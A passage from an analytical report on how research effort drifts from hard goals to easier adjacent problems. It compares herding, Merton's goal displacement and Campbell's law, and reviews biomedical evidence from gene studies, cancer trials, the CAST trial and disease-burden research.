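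The comparison is weak evidence. Roughly one person in 640,000 has Tangier disease, according to *Tangier Disease*, a report on two patients, and that rarity could itself have slowed the search. APOA1 also only just counts as a medium-value lead in the study's classification.

That classification comes from DisGeNET, a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. Hoelzemann and colleagues called a link low-value if its score was below the 60th percentile, medium-value up to the 90th, and a breakthrough above that. They recorded the best link found for each disease by 2000, then checked what had happened by 2019. Tangier disease and Gardner syndrome already had breakthroughs by 2000, so neither is in the group with only a medium-value link.

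The paper's headline result is that diseases with a medium lead were 16 percentage points less likely to have a breakthrough than diseases with only poor leads. It also gives an average delay of 2.8 years. The introduction, which reports these figures, mentions 3,864 diseases, but the main sample described later has 5,519, each with at least 10 publications. The main regressions use 4,760 of those and give smaller effects:

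| Diseases included | Number in regression | Change in chance of a breakthrough | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 5 publications | 5,641 | −4 points (not significant) | 0.9 years |
| At least 10 publications (main sample) | 4,760 | −10.5 points | 1.7 years |
| More than 15 publications | 4,149 | −12 points | 2.1 years |
| More than 25 publications | 3,355 | −16 points | 2.8 years |

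The headline figures match only the last row. The estimates all point in the same direction, but 10.5 points and 1.7 years are the better summary because they come from the paper's main sample.

Some diseases may have no breakthrough gene to find, and if so, scientists were right to settle for a medium one. Hoelzemann and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 3,581 diseases that had a breakthrough by 2019. The delay shrank to about nine months and was no longer statistically significant, but scientists had still explored fewer new genes in the five years after 2000.

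The score is also an imperfect measure of a gene's value. It reflects the evidence as of 2020, not what scientists knew in 2000, and it rises slightly with the number of publications, so researchers can raise a gene's score by continuing to study it. With scores from 2015, the estimates fell to about 5 points and 0.9 years, and the first was only weakly significant.

Diseases with medium leads may differ from others in ways that also make breakthroughs harder. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used an instrumental variable, something that affects which leads turn up early but should not otherwise affect the outcome. Many human genes have a counterpart in laboratory mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and these genes appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier on average. If many of a disease's genes with mouse counterparts are medium-value, scientists are more likely to find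 a medium lead early because those genes are convenient to study.

By this method, a medium lead reduced the chance of a breakthrough by 60 points and delayed it by 15.9 years. These estimates are not comparable with the 10.5 or 16 points from ordinary regressions. The 60-point and 15.9-year estimates compare diseases with a medium lead to all other diseases, most of which already had a breakthrough by 2000, so much of the gap comes from the choice of comparison group. DisGeNET also gives a gene extra points for evidence from mice, so the instrument is not fully independent of the scores. The mouse evidence supports the direction of the effect but does not give a reliable estimate of its size.

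The clearest evidence for the mechanism is that scientists explored fewer new genes after a find. After the first medium-value link for a disease, the number of new genes explored per paper fell by about 24 percent relative to the average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. It fell by about 35 percent after a breakthrough, when there was less reason to keep looking.

Continuing to work on a medium-value gene might still be worthwhile if it led to discoveries elsewhere. Hoelzemann and colleagues ran a rough test of this using related diseases. A gene with a medium-value link to one disease was only 2.5 percentage points more likely to be a breakthrough for a related disease, compared with 23 points for a gene that was a breakthrough for the first disease. The test doesn't count indirect benefits, such as new laboratory methods.

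They also report that the effect disappears where more scientists compete, but the evidence for this is weak. Among diseases with the fewest investigators, a medium lead lowered the chance of a breakthrough by about 17 points. Among those with the most, the estimated drop was 4 points, but the standard error was 15, so a true drop of 17 points is also plausible. The estimated delays were nearly the same, at 2.5 and 2.3 years.

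### What carries over to mission research

All payoffs in the model use the same unit. The medium project is worth 6 to the person who chooses it and adds 6 to the group's total, and nobody claims that it is worth more. The model therefore shows herding without bad incentives, but not tractability substitution, which requires people to overstate what their work contributes. It also can't show how visible output diverges from a mission, because the two are the same thing in the model.

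To add that gap to the example, suppose people still get 6 units of credit for a medium project, but transfer is only 10 percent, so the project contributes 0.6 to the mission. Their credit hasn't changed, so they behave as before. When all five take the medium project, the mission gains 6 in total, whereas the expected gain with four explorers is about 58. Herding reduced what the group could have earned by about a fifth in the original example, and here it reduces the mission's gain by nine-tenths.

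The fact that most of a field is working on one approach doesn't by itself show that its incentives are bad. Researchers can also crowd together when they have no careers to protect. In *Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI agents worked for nearly 12 days on a technical problem with one shared score. They chose their own experiments and could see one another's results. After about five days, the best score had stalled and more than a third of the agents' activity was on variations of one idea. The researchers then showed the agents which approaches they had neglected and told eight of them to read this before choosing experiments. Within three hours, an agent working on a neglected approach set a new best score.

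That improvement was tiny, and there was no control run without the change. The share of activity on one idea also depended on how similar two experiments had to be to count as the same idea, and a stricter threshold would have put it at about 8 percent. Unlike the people in the model, the agents weren't earning private payoffs. But their behavior shows that public results and a common goal don't guarantee a broad search.

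Free-riding needs a different remedy from bad incentives. In the original example, credit already matches the mission perfectly, so trying to improve the match would do nothing. A funder could instead pay people to explore. A bonus of 1.5 for trying a project that nobody else has taken would be enough to get all four unknown projects explored. The bonuses would cost 6 and raise the expected total by 17.

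A real funder would find it much harder to set that bonus. In the model, everyone knows that a fifth of projects are excellent, and a single attempt reveals what a project is worth. The warning teams in the landslide programme don't know whether any method will work, and one failure may only mean that they applied a method badly. The model gives a reason to pay for exploration, but a funder still has to judge how likely that exploration is to succeed.

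Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest two other remedies. One is to gather data on the whole field at once, as the Human Genome Project did, so that no single option stands out just because someone studied it. The other is to delay publishing intermediate results unless they point strongly to an excellent project. Delay has a drawback that their model omits, which is that other researchers can't check or correct work they haven't seen. Someone would also have to judge in advance that a result was only medium, and if they were wrong, they would be withholding evidence of an excellent project.

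## How does it differ from Merton's goal displacement and Campbell's law?

Herding on a known result is only one reason most of a programme's researchers might end up on an adjacent problem. Social scientists have described two other ways an organisation can lose sight of its purpose: goal displacement, which concerns rules, and Campbell's law, which concerns indicators. Either can look like tractability substitution from outside, but they need different remedies.

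### Merton's rule-bound officials

In a 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), Merton explained why officials cling to rules. A bureaucracy works only if its officials behave predictably, so they have to feel a strong duty to follow its rules. Organisations tend to instil more of this feeling than the job needs, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Officials then come to care about the rules themselves instead of their purpose. In Merton's phrase, "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". They apply the rules rigidly, which goes wrong in cases the rule-makers did not foresee.

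One of Merton's examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. In 1927 Balchen declared that he intended to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. During that time he went to Antarctica with Byrd, on a ship flying the American flag, and stayed in a region the United States had some claim to. The naturalisation bureau decided he had been out of the country, because it had no authority to treat the camp as American soil.

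Merton traced much of this rigidity to secure careers, in which pensions and promotion by seniority reward officials for conforming and give them little reason to compete. He thought officials resisted change perhaps more from pride in their craft than from self-interest. He also thought they seldom fully saw the problem, because the rules had taken on a symbolic meaning for them.

Merton's officials become rigid partly because their jobs are safe, while researchers who depend on grant renewals are in nearly the opposite position. Longer grants might therefore keep a warning team working on warnings, but more job security would not help the naturalisation bureau.

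Merton also drew on Thorstein Veblen's idea of trained incapacity, in which skills that once served people well cause them to make mistakes when conditions change. This fits the landslide programme more closely, because someone who has made maps for six years may keep making them after the original reason for switching to maps has gone.

### Goals that are hard to observe

Few research programmes have rules as strict as a naturalisation bureau's. *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* (Warner and Havens, 1968) is more relevant to mission research because it connects displacement with goals that are hard to define.

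*Evaluation of International Organizations* (1969) describes this difficulty among international non-governmental organisations, which can't directly measure aims such as increasing international understanding. If they pick a more concrete intermediate goal, they may keep pursuing it after it has stopped serving the original one. If they instead track indexes, such as citations of their publications, they may mistake the indexes for the goal. Public agencies have a similar problem. *Goal Displacement* (Bohte and Meier, 2000) points out that the final social effects of an agency's work are hard to judge, so people often evaluate it by outputs such as inspections or solved criminal cases.

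A province that wants to give villages an hour's warning of landslides has a concrete goal, but for years it can hardly tell whether it is making progress, because slopes with sensors on them rarely fail. Alignment researchers who work on systems far beyond human ability have a similar problem, because they can't test their methods on such systems until someone builds them.

Warner and Havens also wrote about goal diversion, which *Change Can Be Good* (Tremblay-Boire, 2014) summarises as an organisation replacing a goal it cannot attain with one that is easier to attain. This is the nearest older idea to tractability substitution, but it differs in two ways. In tractability substitution, researchers can leave a target problem even if it is attainable, because another problem yields results sooner. And an organisation can divert its goal openly, whereas in tractability substitution the stated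 goal stays the same.

### Campbell's law

In the 1970s, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on methods for evaluating social programmes, stated his law that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's law is similar: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (Bornmann, 2014) applies Goodhart's law to science.

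One of Campbell's examples is an experiment in Texarkana, where contractors gave extra teaching to children who were behind at school. The contractors' pay depended on how much each pupil's test scores rose, and they taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They argued in defence that the agreed goal was to raise scores on that one test. Campbell thought achievement tests could be valuable under normal teaching but lost their value as a measure once scores became the goal. He admitted that most of his evidence for the law was anecdotal.

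The contractors may have been making excuses, but people can also sincerely confuse a measure with what it measures. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) reports on research into "surrogation", the tendency to mentally replace a strategy with its metrics. The article also mentions the bank Wells Fargo, where employees created millions of customer accounts to meet sales targets. Probably not all of them thought they were serving customers.

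Another of Campbell's examples is closer to tractability substitution. When an employment office rated its staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. If they did this only to raise their ratings, they would have no reason to continue once their managers stopped counting placements. But if nobody knew how to help the harder cases, or staff preferred clients they could place, ending the count would not change much.

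Tractability substitution also doesn't require anyone to corrupt an indicator. The mapping teams can report their accuracy scores honestly, and those scores can correctly measure how good the maps are.

### Two tests

The table compares the three mechanisms in their pure forms.

| | Goal displacement | Campbell's law | Tractability substitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What replaces what | A rule replaces the purpose behind it | A score replaces the quality it stands for | An adjacent problem replaces the target problem |
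| Condition needed | Strong attachment to rules | An indicator that affects money, jobs or reputation | A neighbouring problem that yields results sooner, and weak checks on claims about transfer |
| What insiders believe | Following the rules is the job | The score is the goal, or they know they are gaming it | The adjacent work helps the mission more than it does |
| What happens if the funder abolishes the indicator | Little changes | Effort returns to the real work | Most effort stays on the adjacent problem |
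| What happens if the hard problem becomes easy | Little changes, unless the rules allow the new method | Little changes, unless the new method raises the score | Effort returns to the target problem |
| Remedy | Let people depart from a rule when it defeats its purpose | Drop the indicator, or have outsiders check it | Protect work on the target problem and check claims about transfer |

The two rows that begin "What happens if" can serve as tests. Suppose the landslide programme could have gone wrong in several ways, and that two changes are made separately to each of these histories. In the first, the province abolishes any scores or counts it uses. In the second, an engineer finds a way to trigger small landslides safely in a disused quarry, so a team can test a warning method twenty times in a season instead of waiting years for a slope to fail.

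**Goal displacement.** The province wants comparable records, so it allows sensors only on slopes that surveyors approved in the spring. The quarry isn't an approved slope, so the teams don't use it. Eight of the ten teams still work on warnings. One summer, an unapproved slope begins to crack, which is the kind of event they have been waiting for. The nearest team applies for permission to move its sensors, but the slope collapses before anyone replies. Abolishing scores would make no difference, because the teams are following a rule. The province needs to tell them what the rule is for and when they may break it.

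**Campbell's law.** The province funds teams according to the share of landslides that their alerts catch. The teams soon learn to issue an alert whenever it rains. Suppose a year has 120 rainy days and 20 landslides, each on a different day, and 19 of the landslides happen on rainy days. The alerts catch 95 percent of the landslides, but 101 of the 120 are false alarms, and villagers stop leaving their homes. If the province abolishes the score, the teams no longer have a reason to send these alerts and can go back to studying slopes. The quarry wouldn't achieve this while the score remained, because better methods would mainly reduce false alarms, which don't affect the score.

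**Tractability substitution.** In the programme's original history, most teams end up making maps. The official in charge judges them by their annual reports, so there is no formal score to abolish. Even if she stopped reading the reports, mapping would still give people results to show their next employer, and warning research would not. But once the quarry opens, warning teams can also get results within a season, and several mapping teams apply to switch.

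A publication count could speed up a drift that has already begun. In the earlier example, half of the researchers without results left in each round, and the target problem's share of the field fell from 50 to 21 percent in three rounds. Suppose a funder that counts publications is stricter, so that 80 percent of those without results leave each round. Then 28 percent of researchers on the target problem stay each round, compared with 76 percent of those on adjacent problems, and the target problem's share falls to 5 percent after three rounds.

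If the funder drops the count after the first round, when the share is 27 percent, the share still falls to 13 percent by the third. Dropping the count only slows the decline, because the adjacent problem still yields results more often. A funder who saw this partial improvement might wrongly conclude that the count had been the whole problem, or that it had never mattered.

Real programmes would give less clear results. After years of mapping, researchers may lack the skills to go back to warning research, so effort could return slowly even in a pure Campbell case. If experiments at the quarry were easy to publish, it could also attract people who only want to raise their publication count. Using both tests therefore helps, as does allowing time for people to retrain.

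Neither test shows whether anyone has exaggerated the value of the adjacent work. The people in Hoelzemann and colleagues' model make no false claims, yet they too would stay put without a metric and move once a better project became known. The tests help explain why effort moved, but someone still has to compare the programme's claims about its maps with how much the maps help.

### Evidence from research assessment

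The best starting point for evidence that these problems occur together is *Evaluation practices and effects of indicator use* (De Rijcke, Wouters, Rushforth and colleagues, 2016), a literature review written for an English inquiry into research metrics. It cites the bibliometrics researcher Linda Butler, who argued that an assessment system affecting money or reputation tends to have two effects. Scoring well becomes the goal, and scientists change their research, for example by avoiding risky topics. Butler thought the second effect might be harder to recognise. The review uses "goal displacement" for the pursuit of scores, which is closer to what this report calls Campbell's law than to Merton's attachment to rules.

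Some of the clearest evidence on scores comes from Australia. Butler found that publications rose sharply at universities after the government tied their funding to publication counts, but not in parts of the research system without such funding. The formula gave the same credit for any peer-reviewed article, and the increase was especially large in the third quartile of journals, which are easier to get into. Australia's share of the world's publications rose while its citation impact declined.

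British researchers also seem to have adjusted to what assessors wanted. A study of publications from 1985 to 2003 found different patterns before successive national assessments, depending on whether the assessment emphasised quantity or quality. This is a weak version of the abolition test, since the indicator changed and publishing behaviour apparently changed with it. The result suggests that at least part of the behaviour depended on the indicator, but it doesn't show whether anyone went back to a harder problem.

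The evidence on choice of topic is thinner. Bornmann lists pressure to move toward mainstream or more highly esteemed fields among the effects of research metrics. De Rijcke and colleagues cite one work arguing that audits push researchers toward mainstream topics with the best chance of publication in top journals, and another finding that unusually ambitious projects seem less likely to be funded as grant systems become more standardised. An Australian study of 21 disciplines found that in ten of them, the four types of publication that counted for funding differed from the four that researchers considered most important. The study warned that researchers might abandon some kinds of work as a result. Ràfols and Stirling expect evaluation by indicators both to narrow what researchers do and to turn the indicators into goals.

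These findings are consistent with the mixed history, in which a publication count gives researchers another reason to choose an adjacent problem. But mainstream topics aren't always easy, and these studies don't measure how much the favoured work contributes to a practical goal.

Even the effect on publication numbers is disputed. In Spain, some researchers credited an evaluation system introduced in 1989 with a rise in publications. Others pointed out that the research budget and the number of scientists had also grown, and found no clear effect when they tried to isolate the system's influence. De Rijcke and colleagues call the evidence for unintended effects "at best partial" and say it may be virtually impossible to separate the effects of evaluation from other influences.

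Assessments may affect researchers mainly through their reputations, which complicates the abolition test. A published ranking could change behaviour even if no money depended on it. A funder who stops using publication counts hasn't abolished the indicator if universities still use them to hire people. The Australian Research Council dropped its journal rankings after research managers began to set targets based on the top categories. Comparing what Australian researchers worked on before and after that decision would be a useful test, provided that managers also stopped using the rankings.

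### Are they all one incentive problem?

An economist might object that these are all examples of the principal–agent problem. A principal, such as a funder, pays an agent, such as a research team, to do something the principal can't fully observe. The agent then does whatever the principal rewards, which may not be what the principal wants. Kerr (1975) describes many such situations. For example, American voters hope politicians will say frankly how they would pay for their plans, but tend to punish those who do and reward those who speak only of broad goals.

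Much of this objection is right. In the Campbell history, the province rewards alerts although it wants safe villages. In the substitution history, it rewards visible output although it wants progress on warnings. In both, the problem would be much smaller if the province could see how much each team had contributed to the mission.

But conflicting incentives don't explain every case. Merton's officials follow rules partly out of pride and loyalty, so they might continue even if nobody rewarded them. A researcher who pays for her own work has no principal to please, yet she may still flinch from a hard problem, as Wentworth's Carol does, and changing how funders reward results wouldn't prevent that.

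Even where incentives are the cause, the general advice to reward what you want is hard to follow when nobody can yet measure it. Knowing the cause helps a funder decide what to try instead. If the teams are gaming a score, abolishing it may be enough. But if they moved because they were getting so few results on the target problem, most of them will stay where they are after the score is gone, and the funder will have lost a source of information about their work. The funder would do better to support people through long periods without results, or to pay for something like the quarry that makes the target problem easier to study.

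## What does the evidence from biomedical research show?

Medical research is a good place to look for the streetlight effect because its goal is better health, and public databases record what researchers publish, which trials they run and how much harm each disease does. Researchers have used these records to study which genes get attention, how trial length affects which cancer treatments people test, and whether research matches the burden of disease.

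### Genes that few people study

A draft of the human genome appeared around 2000 and gave biologists thousands of new genes to study, but most biologists kept working on the genes they already knew. According to BioWorld, Aled Edwards and colleagues argued in a 2011 comment in Nature that over 75 percent of protein research still concerned the 10 percent of proteins known before the genome was mapped. They blamed cautious funding and peer review, along with a shortage of research tools.

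The data are in a companion paper by Isserlin, Bader and colleagues (2011), *The human genome and drug discovery after a decade*. It covers several protein families, including the 518 human kinases, enzymes that regulate other proteins and are common drug targets. The 50 kinases with the most papers up to 2002 accounted for 84 percent of kinase papers in that period, 77 percent from 2003 to 2008, and 74 percent in 2009. The 300 least studied kinases accounted for 5 percent in 2009.

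The popular kinases may be popular because they are important. Nuclear receptors, a family of 48 proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and similar molecules, allow a better test of this. Biologists discovered about 30 of them around the mid-1990s and knew little about what any of them did. Drug companies then tried to make chemical probes for the whole family but succeeded with only some receptors. A probe is a compound that activates or blocks one particular protein, so that researchers can see what the protein does.

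By 2009, all 19 of the most studied receptors had a good probe that any laboratory could get, compared with 2 of the other 29. Papers on a receptor also tended to increase relative to those on the rest of the family after its probe came out. Ion channels had few such probes, and research on them followed genetic links to disease more closely.

This suggests that the availability of tools for studying a receptor leads to more research on it, but Isserlin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the relationship is causal. A receptor that readily binds a small molecule may also make a better drug target, which is a good reason to study it. The six most studied receptors all had drugs on the market.

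But someone has to fund the first tool for studying these proteins. Edwards told The Scientist that this involves a circular argument, because scientists usually justify a project by the protein's importance, and nobody has studied these proteins closely enough to show that they matter.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, used a statistical model to predict how many papers each of 12,948 human genes had, based on 430 physical, chemical and biological features of the genes. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match. Fifteen of the features did nearly as well on their own (0.61). Many of these fifteen, such as the amount of a gene's product that cells make, affect how easily biologists could study the gene with older methods.

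Adding the number of papers on the matching genes in laboratory animals and other model organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. Early discovery also had a lasting effect. The 16 percent of genes that had appeared in a paper by 1991 accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

A similar model predicted how much the NIH spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Although the NIH's purpose is to improve health, known links between genes and diseases predicted its spending much less well on their own (0.43), and adding them to the model raised the correlation only to 0.73.

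However, some of the 15 features reflect a gene's importance as well as how convenient it is to study. One is how rarely people carry damaging mutations in the gene, which suggests how badly they need it. A newer study, *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*, found that neglected genes tend to be evolutionarily younger, active in fewer tissues and less conserved between species. These traits make them harder to study, but poorly conserved genes may also matter less on average.

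Stoeger and colleagues compared attention with importance more directly. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show genetic signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait, but they received 13 times as much attention. That looks excessive, although attention need not rise in proportion to the chance that a gene matters.

Difficulty is also less of a reason to avoid understudied genes than it used to be. About 27 percent of genes had never had a full paper devoted to them, but for 83 percent of those, public databases already held data that could help researchers plan experiments. Stoeger and colleagues recommend stable, long-term support for people who study such genes, which fits the results for Hughes investigators.

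### Lost between the screen and the paper

Modern screens test thousands of genes at once, so they should find neglected genes as readily as famous ones. In *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024) compared the genes each screen identified (hits) with those that researchers then named in the title or abstract of their paper.

| What the screen does | Studies | Different genes found | Named in a title or abstract |
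| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disables genes one by one (CRISPR) | 15 | 9,268 | 18 (0.2%) |
| Measures changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 (0.9%) |
| Finds proteins that bind to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 (3.9%) |
| Links genetic variants to human traits | 450 | 1,043 | 413 (39.6%) |

The low percentages mean little by themselves, because an abstract has no room for thousands of genes. The choice of which genes to name is more informative. In the first two kinds of screen, the hits as a whole were about as well studied as human genes in general, but those named in abstracts were much better studied. Later papers that cited the screens also focused mostly on well-known genes. So researchers drop the neglected genes somewhere between the experiment and the write-up, though Richardson and colleagues could not tell at which step.

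Researchers may have good reasons for this. The gene-activity screens flagged almost every human protein-coding gene at least once, so a hit is weak evidence that a gene is important. A researcher with hundreds of hits might sensibly prefer one that other evidence already supports. The screens that link variants to traits produce far shorter lists, and the bias was smaller in those screens. Their typical hit was already better studied than 75 percent of genes, and their typical named hit was better studied than 85 percent.

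The neglect of some genes in Alzheimer's research is harder to explain away. An NIH initiative had identified a set of genes as promising treatment targets, but 44 percent of them had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

Fear of being ignored does not seem to justify the focus on well-studied genes. Since 2001, papers on less studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones, and among papers that report large screens, a gene's popularity made no significant difference to citations. But as with the risky projects that Foster and colleagues studied, these figures leave out failed work that never became a paper.

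Richardson and colleagues also tested 45 possible influences on which hits researchers named, and 33 mattered in at least one kind of screen. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a large public collection had a plasmid (a ring of DNA that biologists use to put a gene into cells) for the gene. That could mean that available tools draw researchers to a gene, or only that laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study.

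COVID-19 provided a new test, since nobody could have studied a gene's role in the disease before it existed. Early in the pandemic, *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* reported that researchers were still neglecting genes flagged by genome-wide data unless they had already been well studied. Nobody yet knew, however, how much each gene mattered in COVID-19.

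### Cancer trials that finish sooner

For cancer, the best evidence concerns how long it takes to test a drug. To win approval, a company usually has to show that patients who take the drug live longer. That takes far more time when most patients survive for a decade than when most die within a year or two.

*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) describes two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. One, funded by a company, tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. It followed patients for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years in all. The other, funded by the US National Cancer Institute, tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. It followed patients for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

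Budish and colleagues matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. There were nearly 12,000 trials for cancers that had spread widely, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10 percent, and just over 6,000 for cancers that had not spread, which had a rate of about 70 percent. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Across the 201 groups, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7 percent fewer trials, and adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the relationship.

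There might be fewer promising ideas for drugs to treat early cancers, or dying patients might be more willing to try new drugs. To test such explanations, Budish and colleagues used surrogate endpoints, quicker measurements that regulators accept in place of survival. In leukaemia and other blood cancers, doctors can see from blood cell counts and bone marrow whether a drug is working. Regulators relied on surrogates for 92 percent of approved drugs for blood cancers, compared with 53 percent for other cancers.

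Blood cancers had 112 percent more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of blood cancer trials did not fall as survival rose. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. If blood cancers had more trials only because they were easier to treat, they should have had more among the cancers that kill quickly too. They could still differ from other cancers in some way that matters only when patients live longer.

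This is similar to the quarry test from the landslide programme, in that some slow problems gained a faster way to get results and then attracted more work. But Budish and colleagues compared different cancers, rather than the same cancer before and after it got a surrogate endpoint.

### Patents or impatience?

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid long trials. A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file when they invent a drug, so an 18-year trial leaves them little time to sell it without competition. Investors may also want quick returns. Neither reason applies to a scientist running a publicly funded trial, so comparing privately and publicly funded trials helps separate commercial incentives from scientific ones.

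For every 10-point rise in the survival rate, there were 8.6 percent fewer public trials and about 13 percent fewer private ones. About a third of the private decline is therefore specific to private funding. The contrast is clearest among trials that lasted more than 20 years. About 120 of these had a known sponsor, and essentially all were public.

The decline in public trials could have causes other than scientists' impatience. Even an ideal funder would prefer a trial that helps patients sooner, and public trials often test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed. But public funders may deliberately support slow trials because companies won't, which would hide some of the scientists' own preference for quick results. The registry also lacks the sponsor for about half the trials. The comparison is therefore good evidence of a commercial incentive, but it gives only a rough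 idea of how much scientists' own preference adds.

Budish and colleagues also estimated how many years of life patients lost because of slow trials. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the gap was widest where surrogate endpoints save the most time. If other cancers had kept pace, their five-year survival rates would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. That would have added about 1.07 years of life per patient, or about 890,000 years in total for Americans diagnosed in 2003.

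This number is very uncertain. At $100,000 per year of life, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, or about 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life. The number also measures the value of making trials faster, not just the harm from funders' impatience, since faster trials would help patients even if funders didn't mind waiting at all.

### When the quick measure is wrong

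A good surrogate can make a slow problem manageable while keeping research directed at its original goal. The Framingham Heart Study found that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol raise the risk of heart disease. Later trials helped confirm this, and regulators then accepted both as surrogates. Companies used them to win approval for most of the drugs that now prevent heart disease. US death rates from heart disease have halved since 1968, partly because of such drugs and partly because people changed how they live.

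A measure can be closely related to a disease without being a useful target for treatment. For example, levels of the protein PSA tend to rise as prostate cancer progresses, but PSA does not cause the progression, so a drug that lowers it may not help patients live longer.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed how dangerous this mistake can be. Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors could count the extra beats with a portable monitor, and several drugs reduced them. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*, the trial was designed to test whether suppressing the extra beats also prevented sudden deaths.

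According to *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave 2,309 patients one or more of three drugs. A drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. So by the easy measure, the treatment had already worked in everyone in the main trial.

After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide, two of the drugs in the trial, had died (7.7 percent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 percent). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on these drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

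For these two drugs, transfer was negative, because suppressing extra beats came with more deaths. The trial doesn't show how often surrogates fail, or whether doctors had focused on extra beats because they were easy to count. Their theory was plausible and supported by a real correlation, and only a trial that counted deaths showed that it was wrong for these drugs.

### Research and the burden of disease

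The broadest studies compare the amount of research on each disease with the harm the disease causes. They usually measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to death or disability.

Evans, Shim and Ioannidis (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, did this for 111 conditions. They also estimated the market for treating each condition by multiplying the DALYs lost in each country by that country's income per person. Each additional $10 billion in market size was associated with 3.6 percent more articles the following year, and 5.2 percent more clinical trials. Greater worldwide burden did not predict more research. The abstract reports a significant negative effect of burden for every type of article, but in the main results only the effect on clinical trials was clearly negative.

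Within countries, however, an extra 10 million DALYs lost to a disease was associated with about 74 percent more articles on it by local researchers. Since rich countries publish most of the research and have different diseases from poor ones, the global mismatch can arise even if researchers everywhere respond to local needs.

In *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020) found a similar mismatch in papers published from 2010 to 2014 on 134 diseases. Diseases that weigh most heavily on rich countries, such as breast cancer, made up 13 percent of the global disease burden but 34 percent of the papers. Diseases found almost only in poorer countries, such as malaria, made up 14 percent of the burden but 4 percent of the papers. Relative to its burden, the first group got about ten times as much research as the second.

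They also looked for incentives that might explain this. Research by 23 large drug companies had much the same focus as research in general, which may mean that companies influence what public researchers study. In middle-income countries, researchers working without foreign partners were cited more for papers on rich countries' diseases. But leading journals were just as willing to publish papers on the diseases of poorer countries, so the evidence on career incentives is mixed.

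None of this shows that researchers choose diseases because they are easy to study. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues say they did not examine whether the problems were "doable". Disease burden is also an imperfect guide to where research is needed. Doctors already know how to prevent many deaths in childbirth, for example, and better access to care would often help more than new discoveries.

A newer study, *Global distribution of research efforts*, covers papers from 1999 to 2021. Cancer, neurological disorders and digestive diseases received a larger share of research than their share of disease burden, while respiratory infections, maternal and neonatal disorders, and cardiovascular disease received a smaller one. The cardiovascular shortfall is hard to explain by ease of research alone, because heart disease has well-established surrogate endpoints and many patients in rich countries. Perhaps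 it gets less research because good treatments already exist.

### Ranking the evidence

| Evidence | Does ease attract research? | Does the goal suffer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer trials (Budish and colleagues) | Yes, fairly strong evidence | Probably, but the size is very uncertain |
| Probes for nuclear receptors (Isserlin and colleagues) | Probably | Not measured |
| Popular and neglected genes (Stoeger and colleagues; Richardson and colleagues) | Probably, but ease is hard to separate from importance | Some signs, no estimate |
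| CAST | Not tested | Yes, for two drugs |
| Disease burden (Evans and colleagues; Yegros-Yegros and colleagues) | Not tested | Mismatch only |

The cancer study comes first because it compares problems that give results at different speeds, and then examines whether patients lived longer. Only one other work here connects an early convenience to later progress. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that diseases with a medium-value gene lead were less likely to have a breakthrough, but the size of the difference depends heavily on which diseases are included.

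None of these studies demonstrates tractability substitution. The kinase figures show that researchers stayed with familiar proteins, and even branched out a little, not that they left a hard problem they had once worked on. The studies also didn't test whether researchers exaggerate what the easier work contributes. A company that tests a drug for advanced cancer generally says so and doesn't claim to be preventing cancer. To test for exaggeration, someone would have to compare the patient benefits researchers promised in grant applications with what the work delivered years later.

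## When is it right to work on the easier problem?

Working on an easier problem first is often the best way to solve a hard one. Many respected scientists have recommended this approach, but how well it works depends on how much of the easier work carries over to the hard problem and on whether anyone goes back to that problem.

### The case for easier problems

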